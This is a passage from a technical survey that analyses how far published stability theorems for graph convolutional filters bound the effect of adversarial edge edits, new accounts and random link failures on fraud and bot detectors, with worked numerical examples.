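where each sum runs over the neighbours v whose links to u the attacker deleted, added or left alone. A deleted link loses its old entry and an added link gains a new one. A kept link changes only if the degree of u or v does.

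Return to account t, which has two neighbours with 10 links each. Link t to an account w that already has 10 links, all to accounts that also have 10. The degree of t rises from 2 to 3 and that of w from 10 to 11. The row for t sums to

1/√33 + 2 × (1/√20 − 1/√30) ≈ 0.174 + 0.082 = 0.256

The row for w sums to 0.221, and the row for each of t's old neighbours to only 0.041. The largest row sum is therefore 0.256. The operator norm itself comes to about 0.184 if t and w have no neighbour in common, so the row sum is a reasonable estimate here. (With node values of ±1, the sum of row t also limits how far this edit can move t's score.)

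### The structural bound and where it breaks down

Computing a row sum requires the degree of every neighbour. Kenlay and colleagues replace these with a few summary quantities. Let Δ_u⁻ and Δ_u⁺ be the numbers of links deleted and added at u, and let δ_u and δ′_u be the smallest degree among u's neighbours before and after. Let α_u be the largest relative degree change among u and its original neighbours. Their Theorem 1 is

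‖E‖ ≤ max_u { Δ_u⁻/√(d_u δ_u) + Δ_u⁺/√(d′_u δ′_u) + [α_u/(1 − α_u)] (d_u − Δ_u⁻)/√(d_u δ_u) }

The first two terms treat every deleted or added neighbour as if it had the smallest degree in the neighbourhood. The third term covers the links that remain. If no degree shrinks by more than a fraction α, the product d_u d_v falls to no less than (1 − α)² times its old value, so the entry 1/√(d_u d_v) grows by at most a fraction α/(1 − α) of its old value. An increase in degree changes the entry by less.

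In the example, the overestimate comes from v, one of t's neighbours. t's degree rises by half, from 2 to 3, so α_v = 0.5 and α_v/(1 − α_v) = 1. Because t is a neighbour of v, the smallest degree among v's neighbours is at most 2, and the third term is at least 10/√(10 × 2) = 2.236. Only one of v's ten links has changed, by 0.041, but the theorem assumes that all ten lead to accounts with degrees as small as t's and have changed by as much as the bound permits.

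A bound of 2.236 is vacuous because the eigenvalues of S lie between −1 and 1 for every graph, so even rewriting the whole graph cannot change S by more than 2 in norm.

The bound is much tighter on a graph where every account has 100 links. Linking two of these accounts gives a largest row sum of 0.0149, and Theorem 1 gives 0.0201. The theorem is therefore useful when degrees are high and even, but poor when an account with few links is linked to one with many. Kenlay and colleagues expect the bound to be loose in practice and value it for showing which edits are small, namely those made between high-degree nodes and spread over the graph. A defender who has a specific edit to assess should compute its row sum or norm directly.

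### New accounts and low degrees

Theorem 1 also has two conditions that new accounts violate. No node may be isolated before or after the attack, and every α_u must be below 1, so no node may double its degree. An account with one link violates the second condition if it gains another.

The row sum still works in these cases, and it shows that the edits are large. If t gains a link from an account with no other links, the new entry is 1/√3 = 0.577 and row t sums to 0.659, compared with 0.256 for the link to w. If an account of degree d gains k links from accounts with no other links, the norm of E is at least √(k/(d + k)). This lower bound is the same for one such link at t as for 84 at a YelpChi review with the average degree of 168.

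Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2020), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks under Edge Rewiring*, give a quick check for this problem. The operator norm of E is at least as large as its largest entry, so an edit between two low-degree nodes is always large. In the extreme case, where two accounts with no links link to each other, the new entry and the norm are both 1, half of the largest possible norm. Yet the edit changes no other account's row, so a bound that depends only on ‖E‖ allows for an effect on t that this edit cannot have.

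Many graph convolutional networks link each node to itself before normalising, which adds a constant γ = 1 to every degree. The 2020 paper finds that a larger γ can make the change in the matrix smaller, but it considers only edits that leave every degree unchanged. A larger γ can make the change larger when the edit links a new account to the graph. When an account with no links connects to t, the norm of the change is 0.58 with γ = 0 and at least 0.70 with γ = 1, because the new account's diagonal entry falls from 1 to 0.5.

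### Rewiring that preserves degrees

The kept links drop out of the row sum if no degree changes. The 2020 paper studies an operation of this kind, double edge rewiring, which deletes the links u–v and u′–v′ and adds u–u′ and v–v′. All four nodes keep their degrees. If R_u is the number of such operations that involve u, and δ_u is now the smallest degree among the nodes that u gains or loses as neighbours, then

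‖E‖ ≤ max_u 2R_u/√((d_u + γ)(δ_u + γ))

For one rewiring with γ = 0 and all four degrees equal to 10, the bound is 0.2, which is also the exact norm. If all four degrees are 2 instead, the bound is 1.

This result fits a communication network whose nodes always run at full capacity better than it fits most detection graphs. Researchers have also used nearly unchanged degrees as a sign that an attack would go unnoticed. But each rewiring requires two deletions and four suitable accounts. The fraud gangs and bots in the attacks described earlier could only add links, so a guarantee for degree-preserving edits would not cover any of those attacks.

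### What the experiments found

To see how loose their 2021 bounds are, Kenlay and colleagues generated random graphs of 100 nodes from six models, with average degrees between 3 and 5.8. They edited 10% of the edges, which is about 15 to 29 edits, and repeated each experiment 100 times. They compared six ways to choose the edits:

- random deletions
- random additions
- half random deletions and half random additions
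- double edge rewiring
- an adversarial attack that follows the gradient of the filter's error
- a greedy method that keeps the largest row sum as small as it can.

The operator norm and the largest row sum had a correlation of 0.90, so the row sum tracks the norm well on these graphs. The greedy method produced the smallest norms.

The bound in Theorem 1 was close to exact in some of the rewiring runs. Its term for kept edges was the loosest of the three, as in the example of t. The bound was generally poor on Barabási–Albert graphs, where a few hubs have many edges and most nodes have few. On these graphs, the adversarial attack tended to pick low-degree nodes, while the greedy method picked edges to hubs. On graphs where every node had degree 3, the attack tended to add edges next to one another.

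One attack produced the largest matrix changes in these experiments, and the attack on Cora produced the smallest. The choice of matrix probably explains part of the difference. Edits at low-degree nodes are large in a normalised matrix, but in an adjacency matrix they are no larger than any other edit. A node with three links can also lose at most three. The two attacks had different aims as well, as one maximised the filter's error and the other attacked a classifier.

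Kenlay and colleagues discarded every run in which some node at least doubled its degree, because Theorem 1 does not cover those cases. Such runs were more common on graphs with uneven degrees, where adding one edge can double the degree of a node that has only one. The looseness figures therefore exclude the edits that are easiest for an attacker with new accounts.

A large number of edits can also leave the normalised matrix almost unchanged. *On the Stability of Low Pass Graph Filter* (Nguyen, He and Wai, 2021) studies random graphs with equal-sized communities and degrees that grow like log n, where n is the number of nodes. If the edits redraw links at random but keep the link probabilities within and between communities, the norm of the change in the normalised Laplacian is of order 1/√(log n) with high probability, however many links change. This may describe ordinary turnover on a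 platform, but it does not limit an attacker, who can choose edits that would be unlikely at random.

### Relative perturbations may not exist

An absolute norm ignores the strength of the links that change. Gama and colleagues argue that in a weighted graph a given error matters more where links are weak, and so they also use a relative model:

Ŝ = S + ES + SE

Here E is now a symmetric factor that multiplies S, rather than the difference between the matrices. If every link weight grows by 2%, E is 0.01 times the identity matrix, whatever the weights were. The model is still in use. For example, *Stability of Flow Models for Graph Signals* (2026) and *Stable Filters for Generative Modeling of Graph Signals* (2026) apply it to noise in the graph.

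For an edge edit, the defender knows S and Ŝ and has to solve for E. Write M for the plain difference Ŝ − S. The equation M = ES + SE is linear in E, and it separates into single entries when written in terms of the eigenvectors of S. If m_ij and e_ij are the entries of M and E in that basis, then

m_ij = (λ_i + λ_j) e_ij, so e_ij = m_ij/(λ_i + λ_j)

When λ_i + λ_j is close to zero, a small edit can require a very large E. When the sum is exactly zero and m_ij is nonzero, no E satisfies the equation.

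If S is the Laplacian, linking two disconnected parts of a graph is such a case. Let x be 1 on every node of one part and 0 elsewhere. Then Sx = 0, because no link joins nodes with different values, and so xᵀ(ES + SE)x = 0 for every E. The new link joins a node with value 1 to a node with value 0, so xᵀMx = 1. No relative perturbation can therefore produce this edit, however large E is. Renumbering the nodes doesn't change this, because the new graph has one fewer disconnected part than the old one. An unlinked account is a disconnected part by itself, so the model excludes the first link of every new account.

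For the adjacency matrix, the problem arises when two unlinked accounts have exactly the same neighbours, such as two bots whose only link is to the same target. Let x be 1 at the first bot, −1 at the second and 0 elsewhere. Again Sx = 0, because the bots' contributions cancel at every neighbour. Linking the bots gives xᵀMx = −2, so no E exists when the accounts' identities are fixed. The same argument applies to the toy detector's normalised matrix.

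On a connected graph with the Laplacian, E always exists, but it may not be small. Suppose a single link joins two large, dense communities, and an attacker adds a second link between them elsewhere. The eigenvector that separates the communities has a very small eigenvalue, which the new link roughly doubles. The matching entry of E is about 0.5, although the attacker added only one link to a graph that may have millions. An entry of 0.5 is too large for the theorems on relative perturbations, which assume that E is small.

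### Account identities and new nodes

Gama and colleagues measure distance after renumbering the nodes of one graph to match the other as closely as possible. In the absolute model, the distance is the smallest value of ‖S − PᵀŜP‖ over all permutation matrices P. They do this because renumbering the nodes and reordering their input values to match only reorders a graph filter's outputs in the same way.

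Kenlay and colleagues object in both papers that treating node labels as arbitrary is unsuitable for a social network. The numbering of corners in a polygon mesh is arbitrary, but a node's label in a social network is a user's identity and should stay fixed when the links change.

The distance between two graphs after renumbering can be zero even when the edit changes which account the toy detector flags. Suppose t has its two suspicious neighbours, an honest account h has two honest-looking neighbours, and each of these four neighbours has 10 links. Four deletions and four additions exchange the neighbours of t and h. The new graph is the old one with the labels t and h swapped, so the distance after renumbering is zero. But t's score goes from 0.447 to −0.447, and the detector flags h instead. With the labels fixed, the adjacency change has norm √8, or about 2.83.

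The renumbered distance is therefore never larger than the fixed-label distance, and it can be zero even when the verdicts change. Nguyen and colleagues note the same inequality for the distance between filters, and they keep the labels fixed, as do Gany and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues also leave out renumbering but show how to add it to their framework. Fixed labels are also easier to compute with. According to Kenlay and colleagues, finding the best renumbering is at least as hard as testing whether two graphs are identical apart from their labels, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

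Renumbering is less of a problem for call graphs, because a readout that averages over functions gives the same score whatever order the functions are in. Renumbering is harmless only if each function's features move with its label, but an attacker who rewires the calls leaves the instructions inside each function where they were.

Renumbering doesn't help with node injection either, because injection makes the matrix larger and a permutation can't change a matrix's size. If the original graph already includes unlinked accounts for the attacker to use, the matrices are the same size and the adjacency norm applies again. Suppose an attacker on YelpChi adds all 425 possible links among 25 new reviews and between them and a gang of five. The number of added links is 0.011% of the graph's edge count, but the change has norm 28.4. The norm of the graph's own adjacency matrix is at least its average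 degree of 168, so the change is at most 17% of that norm.

The size of an edit to the normalised Laplacian also depends on the diagonal entry given to a reserved account before it has any links. Kenlay and colleagues' formula sets this entry to 1, and it stays 1 when the account gains its first link. Another common convention sets it to 0 for isolated nodes, so activating even one reserved account raises the entry to 1 and changes the matrix by at least 1 in norm.

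## Bounding the change in a graph filter's output

A defender who knows how large ‖E‖ can get must still work out how far the filter's output can move. For an input vector x, the output is H(S)x before the attack and H(Ŝ)x after it. The operator norm ‖H(Ŝ) − H(S)‖ is the largest distance between these outputs over all inputs of length 1. If the gain h(λ) always lies between −1 and 1, as Gama and colleagues assume, this distance can't exceed 2, so any larger bound is vacuous.

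The steeper the frequency response, the further the output can move. A Lipschitz filter is one whose response changes by at most C times the distance between two eigenvalues:

|h(λ₁) − h(λ₂)| ≤ C |λ₁ − λ₂|

For a smooth response, C is the steepest slope. The toy detector, with h(λ) = λ, has C = 1. PPNP with α = 0.85 is steepest at λ = 1, which gives C = 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67.

No polynomial except a constant stays between −1 and 1 at every real λ, so a non-constant polynomial filter can meet these conditions only on an interval. That interval must contain the eigenvalues of both the original and the attacked graph. For the normalised matrix S, the interval from −1 to 1 is always wide enough, because the eigenvalues of S always lie within it. With the adjacency matrix, an attack can push an eigenvalue up to ‖E‖ beyond the original range, so the defender has to measure C on the wider interval.

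### Three theorems and their conditions

Theorem 1 of Gama and colleagues covers Lipschitz filters and absolute changes, Ŝ = S + E. If ‖E‖ is at most ε and the graph has N nodes, then

‖H(Ŝ) − H(S)‖ ≤ C(1 + δ√N) ε + O(ε²)

The O(ε²) remainder shrinks at least as fast as ε² as ε goes to zero. The eigenvector misalignment is δ = (‖U − V‖ + 1)² − 1, where the columns of V are the eigenvectors of S and the columns of U are those of E. It is zero when S and E share their eigenvectors, and it never exceeds 8 because ‖U − V‖ is at most 2.

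The published theorem measures both distances after renumbering the nodes, which doesn't suit accounts with fixed identities. But the proof starts by fixing the numbering and works for any symmetric E, so the same inequality holds when every account keeps its label and E = Ŝ − S.

Theorem 2 covers relative changes, Ŝ = S + ES + SE. Gama, Ribeiro and Bruna (2019), in *Stability of Graph Neural Networks to Relative Perturbations*, explain the condition it needs with the simplest relative change, in which every link weight grows by the same small fraction ε. Each eigenvalue λ then moves to (1 + ε)λ, so large eigenvalues move furthest. To keep the output steady, the slope of h has to shrink in proportion to 1/λ. An integral Lipschitz filter has this property:

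|h(λ₁) − h(λ₂)| ≤ C |λ₁ − λ₂| / (|λ₁ + λ₂|/2), which implies |λ h′(λ)| ≤ C

Such a filter can be arbitrarily steep near λ = 0 but must flatten at large eigenvalues, which limits what it can detect there. The bound for these filters is 2C(1 + δ√N)ε + O(ε²), where E and its eigenvectors are those of the relative model.

Training alone doesn't produce integral Lipschitz filters, so Gama, Ribeiro and Bruna add a penalty to the training objective, proportional to the largest value of |λ h′(λ)| on an interval chosen beforehand. One interval they suggest is the eigenvalue range of the original graph, but for the reason given above, it may be too narrow once someone has edited the graph. If the penalty is too strong, training sets all the filter's coefficients to zero, which makes the filter perfectly stable but useless because its output is always zero.

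Theorem 3 removes the bound's dependence on N by requiring the relative change E, divided by its norm, to lie within ε of the identity matrix or its negative. The bound is then 2Cε + O(ε²). Gama and colleagues describe the permitted changes as dilations or contractions of the link weights. The amount of change can differ from node to node, but weights cannot grow in one part of the graph and shrink in another.

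Edge edits rarely meet Theorem 3's condition, which requires Ŝ − S to be nearly proportional to S. A single edit changes an adjacency matrix by a matrix with only two nonzero eigenvalues, which cannot be close to a multiple of S unless S has at most two large eigenvalues. Specifically, the condition can hold only if ε is at least the ratio of the third-largest to the largest absolute eigenvalue of S. For three separate communities in which every account has the same number of links, that ratio is 1, so the theorem gives 2C plus a remainder that may be just as large.

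Gama and colleagues wrote these theorems for estimation errors and drift, "instead of crafted attacks", but the inequalities also hold for an E chosen by an attacker if that E meets the theorems' conditions. An attacker makes a difference because of the misalignment term δ√N and the unstated remainder, which are easy to overlook when link weights drift only slightly.

### How the proof produces δ√N

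The proof of Theorem 1 begins by multiplying out each power of S + E and separating the terms that contain E exactly once:

(S + E)^k = S^k + Σ S^r E S^(k−1−r) + R_k

The sum runs from r = 0 to k − 1, and R_k collects every product that contains E at least twice. For k = 2, the sum is ES + SE and R₂ is E².

Next, the proof splits E into an aligned part and a misaligned part. Let M be the diagonal matrix of E's eigenvalues, so that E = UMUᵀ. The aligned part, VMVᵀ, has the eigenvalues of E but the eigenvectors of S. The misaligned part, E_U = E − VMVᵀ, has norm at most δε.

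The aligned part multiplies an eigenvector v_i of S, with eigenvalue λ_i, by m_i, an eigenvalue of E. For input v_i, each of the k products in the sum therefore equals m_i λ_i^(k−1) v_i. Weighting by the coefficients h_k and summing over k gives m_i h′(λ_i) v_i. Since |m_i| ≤ ε and |h′(λ_i)| ≤ C, the aligned part changes the output for v_i by at most Cε. The changes for different eigenvectors are orthogonal, so the same bound holds for any input of length 1.

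The misaligned part sends v_i partly into other eigenvectors v_j. The filter multiplies each such component by

(h(λ_i) − h(λ_j)) / (λ_i − λ_j)

This is the slope of a straight line between two points on the curve of h, so its absolute value is at most C. The change for a single eigenvector is therefore at most Cδε. But the changes for different eigenvectors are no longer at right angles, so the proof adds their lengths. A unit-length input that contains all N eigenvectors in equal amounts has 1/√N of each, so the sum is at most N · (1/√N) · Cδε = √N Cδε.

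The factor √N thus allows for N separate errors all pointing in the same direction. The proof doesn't address whether this can happen for a given edit. The proof of Theorem 2 follows the same steps, with an additional factor λ_i + λ_j in each slope, and the integral Lipschitz condition keeps the product below 2C.

With δ at its maximum of 8, the factor 1 + δ√N is 319 for a graph of 1,582 nodes and 1,715 for YelpChi's 45,900 reviews. *Additive Perturbations of Graph Filters*, a set of University of Pennsylvania lecture slides that presents these theorems, calls this growth "Not that bad". That is defensible in a course about comparing filters, because δ depends on the perturbation and the designer can change only C. For a defender, however, adding one link to YelpChi's adjacency matrix gives a limit of 1,715C, excluding the remainder, and this limit is informative only if C is below 0.0012.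 A defender who could show that δ is small for every permitted edit would get a much tighter limit.

### The remainder for a whole edge

Gama and colleagues give a limit for R_k in their appendix:

‖R_k‖ ≤ Σ (k choose r) ‖E‖^r ‖S‖^(k−r), for r from 2 to k

They then multiply by the filter's coefficients and write the total as O(ε²). The theorem does not state the hidden constant, which depends on ‖S‖ and on every coefficient of the filter.

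The second-order remainder hardly matters for slight errors in link weights, because ε can be arbitrarily small. But adding or deleting an edge changes an unweighted adjacency matrix by at least 1 in norm. For example, suppose a graph consists of two unlinked accounts, so S = 0, and the filter is h(λ) = λ². When the accounts link to each other, the first-order term ES + SE is zero, and the entire change is the remainder E², which has norm 1.

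The toy detector's matrix gives less extreme cases. The table applies both parts of the proof's limit to the filter S⁵, taking ‖S‖ = 1:

| Edit | ‖E‖ | First-order limit | Remainder limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slight change in weights | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Link from t to w, which has 10 links | 0.184 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Link from t to an account with no other links | 0.58 | 2.90 | 5.95 |

Ignoring the remainder is reasonable in the top row, but for the link to w it would omit almost a third of the total. For the new account, the remainder bound is twice the first-order bound, and each bound alone exceeds 2, the largest possible change.

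If the defender uses the adjacency matrix, the bound on the remainder is smaller relative to the first-order bound when the graph is dense. For the fifth power, the leading term of the remainder bound is at most 2‖E‖/‖S‖ times the first-order bound. YelpChi's adjacency matrix has a norm of at least 168, so this ratio is at most 1.2% for one edit. A gang of five with 25 new reviews could add 425 links, which gives ‖E‖ = 28.4 and a ratio of up to 34%. In every case, the defender has to calculate a numerical bound on the remainder before Theorem 1 can support a guarantee.

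### The MovieLens experiment

Gama and colleagues tested their bounds on MovieLens-100k, a set of 100,000 film ratings by 943 users. Each of the graph's 1,582 nodes is a film, linked to the ten films whose ratings correlate most strongly with its own. The task was to predict how each of 583 users had rated *Star Wars* from that user's other ratings. The three models tested were a linear filter, a one-layer network with ordinary filters, and the same network trained with the integral Lipschitz penalty. All three predicted about equally well, with typical errors of 0.83 to 0.84 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the penalty did not reduce accuracy on this task.

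The first experiment changed the graph after training with a random diagonal matrix E, for sizes ε from 0.001 to 1. When E is diagonal, the relative model turns a link weight s_ij into s_ij(1 + e_i + e_j). At ε = 0.1, every weight rose by 18% to 20%. No links appeared or disappeared. The three networks behaved almost identically for small ε, but as ε grew, the penalised network changed less than the other two.

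The theoretical bounds were well above the measured changes. Gama and colleagues attribute this to the eigenvector term, which has to hold for every graph. Their perturbation was mild and chosen to satisfy the condition of Theorem 3, under which the term disappears. The experiment therefore shows that the general bound is loose for nearly uniform rescaling, but not how loose it is for the edits an attacker would make.

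The second experiment is closer to edge editing, because the researchers re-estimated the graph from smaller shares of the ratings, between 10% and 90%, which can change which films are neighbours. The penalised network's output was about ten times more stable than the ordinary network's, and the bounds were again loose. However, these changes came from sampling error, not from an attacker trying to alter a particular prediction.

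### Exact bounds for polynomials and low-pass filters

A small change to the expansion removes the remainder. If the attacked matrix stands on one side of E and the original on the other, then

Ŝ^k − S^k = Σ Ŝ^r E S^(k−1−r), for r from 0 to k − 1

This is an equality. For k = 2 the right-hand side is ES + ŜE, and substituting E = Ŝ − S gives Ŝ² − S². When the eigenvalues of both matrices lie between −1 and 1, neither Ŝ nor S can lengthen a vector, so each of the k terms has norm at most ‖E‖. Kenlay and colleagues use this limit on powers to prove, for any polynomial filter,

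‖H(Ŝ) − H(S)‖ ≤ (Σ k|h_k|) ‖E‖

The result involves no eigenvectors and holds for edits of any size. The constant is 1 for the toy detector and K for a simplified graph convolution that applies S a total of K times with no nonlinearity in between.

An adjacency matrix usually has eigenvalues far larger than 1. Wang, Ollila and Vorobyov (2022), in *Graph Convolutional Neural Networks Sensitivity under Probabilistic Error Model*, prove a version of the bound for such matrices, with the constant Σ k Λ^(k−1) |h_k|, where Λ is the larger of ‖S‖ and ‖Ŝ‖. A defender doesn't know Ŝ in advance but can replace Λ with ‖S‖ + ‖E‖, which is at least as large as Λ.

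The tightness of the polynomial constant depends on the signs of the coefficients. If none of them is negative, Σ k|h_k| equals the slope of h at λ = 1, which is the steepest slope on the interval, so the constant equals C. If the signs alternate, the constant can be far larger than C. For example, the polynomial 16λ⁵ − 20λ³ + 5λ belongs to the Chebyshev family, which the network ChebNet uses to build its filters. Its steepest slope between −1 and 1 is 25, while Σ k|h_k| is 145. The constant is larger because the proof adds up the absolute values of terms that largely cancel in the response.

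Kenlay and colleagues also treat the low-pass filter h(λ) = 1/(1 + aλ) on the normalised Laplacian L, where a is a positive constant. Write X = I + aL for the original graph and Y for the same matrix after the attack. Then

X⁻¹ − Y⁻¹ = X⁻¹ (Y − X) Y⁻¹

All eigenvalues of X and Y are at least 1, so their inverses cannot lengthen a vector. The middle factor is aE. The filter therefore changes by at most a‖E‖, again with no remainder term. In reported experiments with a = 1 on random graphs of 100 nodes, this bound was at least 1.5 times the true change in every run.

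PPNP's spreading matrix is a filter of this kind. Substituting S = I − L turns its response into 1/(1 + aλ), where a = α/(1 − α) and λ is now an eigenvalue of L. For α = 0.85 the constant is 5.67, which equals the response's steepest slope. The matrix's eigenvalues all lie between 0.08 and 1, so no edit can change the matrix by more than 0.92.

Linking account t to w gives ‖E‖ = 0.184 and a bound of 1.04, which is vacuous. On a graph where every account has 100 links, linking two accounts gives an informative bound of at most 0.084. An exact theorem thus covers a practical filter without any condition on eigenvectors, but its usefulness depends mostly on the degrees of the accounts involved.

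### A bound for every Lipschitz filter

The polynomial bound can be much larger than C‖E‖, and the low-pass bound covers one family of responses. Measuring the change in the Frobenius norm gives an exact result for all Lipschitz filters. Let v_i and λ_i be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of S, and w_j and μ_j those of Ŝ. Then, for every i and j,

v_iᵀ (S − Ŝ) w_j = (λ_i − μ_j) v_iᵀw_j

v_iᵀ (H(S) − H(Ŝ)) w_j = (h(λ_i) − h(μ_j)) v_iᵀw_j

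‖H(S) − H(Ŝ)‖_F² = Σ (h(λ_i) − h(μ_j))² (v_iᵀw_j)² ≤ C² Σ (λ_i − μ_j)² (v_iᵀw_j)² = C² ‖E‖_F²

The middle inequality applies the Lipschitz condition to each pair of eigenvalues. The last line holds because writing a matrix in an orthonormal basis does not change its Frobenius norm.

Editing B edges of an unweighted graph changes its adjacency matrix by a matrix E with ‖E‖_F = √(2B), so the output of a C-Lipschitz filter changes by at most C√(2B) for an input of length 1. In the Frobenius norm, this bound is tight in general because the filter h(λ) = λ attains it.

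For one edit on a graph of 1,582 nodes, the exact bound is 1.41C, while Theorem 1 gives up to 319C plus a remainder. Here, Theorem 1's leading term is smaller than the exact bound only if δ is below about 0.01. For any set of edits, ‖E‖_F is at most √N‖E‖, so the exact bound is always smaller than that leading term when δ is 1 or more. The leading term is therefore a valid bound without the remainder in that range, but a defender would have no reason to use it instead of the exact bound.

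The bound C‖E‖ in the operator norm fails for some Lipschitz filters, though it would be even tighter when edits are spread out. For example, if a third account links to one of two linked accounts, the edit has ‖E‖ = 1. The response h(λ) = |λ| has C = 1, but the filter changes by 1.07 in operator norm. Restricting the filters to polynomials doesn't help, because polynomials can approximate |λ| arbitrarily closely on an interval without being any steeper.

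The excess can also grow with the size of the matrix. An example is a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues ±R, ±R², …, ±Rⁿ, where R is very large, under a small perturbation whose entries between the eigenvectors for Rⁱ and −Rʲ are proportional to 1/(i − j). For h(λ) = |λ|, the slope of the line between the points at Rⁱ and −Rʲ is (Rⁱ − Rʲ)/(Rⁱ + Rʲ), which is close to 1 if i > j and close to −1 if i < j.

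To first order, the filter turns those entries into 1/|i − j|. The matrix with entries 1/(i − j) has norm at most π for every n, because its positive and negative entries offset each other. Without the signs, the norm grows like 2 log n, so no fixed multiple of C‖E‖ can bound the change for all Lipschitz filters and all matrix sizes. The eigenvalues in this example are far more spread out than those of a typical graph. For B edits, the exact bound C√(2B) limits the growth in any case, since it doesn't depend on N.

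The Frobenius bound also has a weakness, because it does not depend on where the edits fall. If no two edits share an account, the operator norm ‖E‖ stays at 1 however many edits there are, and the operator-norm bound may be much smaller for a filter with a small polynomial constant. Since both bounds are exact, a defender can calculate both and use the smaller.

On dense graphs, the exact bound can remain informative even when an attacker can change many edges. The average fraud gang on YelpChi could add 2,120 links, which limits the change in the filter's output to 65C for an input of length 1. The filter h(λ) = λ/‖A‖, where A is the adjacency matrix, has C of at most 1/168, so its output changes by at most 0.39. A filter ten times as steep would have a limit of 3.9, which is vacuous. These limits apply to the output over all reviews together, and a guarantee for a single review's verdict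 requires a further step.

### Why theorems about random link failure don't cover an attacker

Several stability theorems treat the changes as random. Gao, Isufi and Ribeiro (2021), in *Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks to Stochastic Perturbations*, had in mind networks such as wireless sensors, whose links fail unpredictably. In their model each link survives with probability p, independently of the others, and the links fail afresh at every step of the filter. For a suitably smooth filter, they bound the expected squared change in the output by

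n d C_L² (1 − p) ‖x‖² + O((1 − p)²)

Here n is the number of nodes, C_L is a version of the integral Lipschitz constant, and d is the largest degree for the adjacency matrix or 2 for the Laplacian. The bound applies to many simultaneous failures, for which the small-perturbation theorems work poorly. Gao and colleagues mention adversarial attacks as a possible cause of such changes, but an attacker doesn't delete links independently at random.

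The average change in a filter's output can be small even if deleting one specific link changes it greatly. Suppose a graph has 1,000 links and each fails independently with probability 0.001. The chance that one specified link fails and all the others survive is about 0.00037. Converting a bound on the average into a bound for that one graph requires dividing by this probability, which multiplies the bound by about 2,700. For five specified deletions, the factor is about 2.7 × 10¹⁵. These factors are for a single-step filter and grow with more steps, because the same links would have to fail at every step. Added links have probability zero in this model, so the bound gives no guarantee against an attacker who adds links.

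Wang, Ollila and Vorobyov model both edge deletions and additions, with one probability that an existing edge disappears and another that a missing edge appears. They bound the expected size of the change in the shift operator and in the network's output, but some of the constants have to come from simulation. They acknowledge that their error model does not cover all adversarial attacks.

The random changes in these tests also differ greatly from an attacker's. The tests on Cora, which has 2,708 nodes, used addition probabilities from 0.03 to 0.3. Even the lowest would add about 110,000 links, over 20 times as many as the graph has. A bot that buys one follower adds a single link and chooses which one.

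The same paper notes an apparent contradiction in the literature. Signal processing research reports that graph convolutional networks are stable under limited perturbations, while computer science research keeps finding attacks that defeat them. Part of the explanation is that these studies make different claims. An attack can succeed without contradicting a stability theorem if the theorem's bound on the change in output is larger than the margin or applies only to an average.

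The table lists the filter results. ‖E‖ is the size of the change unless the entry gives another measure. C is the Lipschitz constant, except in Theorems 2 and 3, where it is the integral Lipschitz constant.

| Result | Shift operator | Change allowed | Limit on the filter's change | Exact or first-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gama and colleagues, Theorem 1 | Any symmetric | Absolute | C(1 + δ√N)‖E‖ | First-order |
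| Gama and colleagues, Theorem 2 | Any symmetric | Relative | 2C(1 + δ√N)‖E‖ | First-order |
| Gama and colleagues, Theorem 3 | Any symmetric | Relative, with E close to a multiple of the identity | 2Cε | First-order |
| Kenlay and colleagues, polynomials | Symmetric, eigenvalues from −1 to 1 | Absolute | (Σ k\|h_k\|)‖E‖ | Exact |
| Wang, Ollila and Vorobyov, polynomials | Any symmetric | Absolute | (Σ k Λ^(k−1) \|h_k\|)‖E‖ | Exact |
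| Kenlay and colleagues, 1/(1 + aλ) | Normalised Laplacian | Absolute | a‖E‖ | Exact |
| Frobenius bound | Any symmetric | Absolute | C‖E‖_F | Exact |
| Frobenius bound for B edits | Unweighted adjacency matrix | B additions or deletions | C√(2B) | Exact |
| Gao and colleagues | Adjacency matrix or Laplacian | Random, independent link failures | n d C_L²(1 − p), for the expected squared change | First-order, average only |

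## Whether detection graphs and filters meet the spectral assumptions

The stability theorems give useful bounds only when the graph and the filter have certain spectral properties. The bound in Theorem 1 is small only if the eigenvectors of the edit are close to those of the graph. Theorem 2 requires the filter's frequency response to flatten at large eigenvalues. A separate result, for low-pass filters under heavy rewiring, requires the graph's communities to persist after the attack.

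### Eigenvector misalignment for a single link

Linking accounts u and v adds a matrix with only two nonzero eigenvalues, 1 and −1, to the adjacency matrix. The eigenvector for 1 has the entry 1/√2 at both u and v, the eigenvector for −1 has 1/√2 at u and −1/√2 at v, and both are zero everywhere else.

Suppose the graph's own eigenvectors are spread out, so that no entry is much larger than 1/√N. The inner product of either edit eigenvector with any graph eigenvector is then at most about √(2/N), or 0.014 for 10,000 accounts. Unit vectors at nearly right angles are about √2 apart, so ‖U − V‖ is at least about √2 and

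δ ≥ (√2 + 1)² − 1 ≈ 4.83

The defender can choose the order and signs of the edit's eigenvectors, and any basis for its null space. The best choice reduces ‖U − V‖ only to about √2. At that value, editing a single link already makes δ more than half its maximum of 8.

For N = 10,000, the factor 1 + δ√N is about 484. With C = 1, the leading term of Theorem 1 is vacuous once ‖E‖ exceeds 0.004. Changing one link in an adjacency matrix gives ‖E‖ = 1, about 240 times too large. In the normalised matrix, ‖E‖ is at least as large as the new entry, so two accounts of equal degree would each need at least 242 links for the bound to be informative. Larger attacks barely reduce the misalignment. If 45 of the 10,000 accounts all link to one another, the main eigenvector of the edit is spread over 45 accounts instead of two, and δ is still at least about 4.6.

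Localised eigenvectors, which have most of their weight on a few nodes, would reduce δ for some edits. If two accounts are linked only to each other, both eigenvectors of the edit that deletes their link are also eigenvectors of the graph, so δ = 0. If two unlinked bots have identical neighbours, the graph shares only one eigenvector with the edit that links them, the one with opposite signs on the two bots, so δ is still large.

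Such pairs must be rare in a graph whose eigenvalues are all different. For δ to be 1 or less, each of the edit's two eigenvectors must have an inner product of at least 0.91 with some eigenvector of the graph. No graph eigenvector can be that close to the eigenvectors of two different pairs, so at most N/2 pairs qualify, or 5,000 of about 50 million in a graph of 10,000 accounts. Restricting the attacker to a set of "fragile" edges therefore helps only if the set excludes almost all other pairs, and even δ = 1 leaves a factor of 101.

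Gama and colleagues point out that δ is known for some families of perturbation, such as smooth deformations of ordinary space. δ is zero when an edit shares all the graph's eigenvectors. One example is linking each account in a ring to the account opposite, but this edit changes every account. For the edits that fraudsters and bots make, δ is usually large, so a defender has to rely on the exact bounds, which still depend on how steep the frequency response is.

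### What a flat response can still separate

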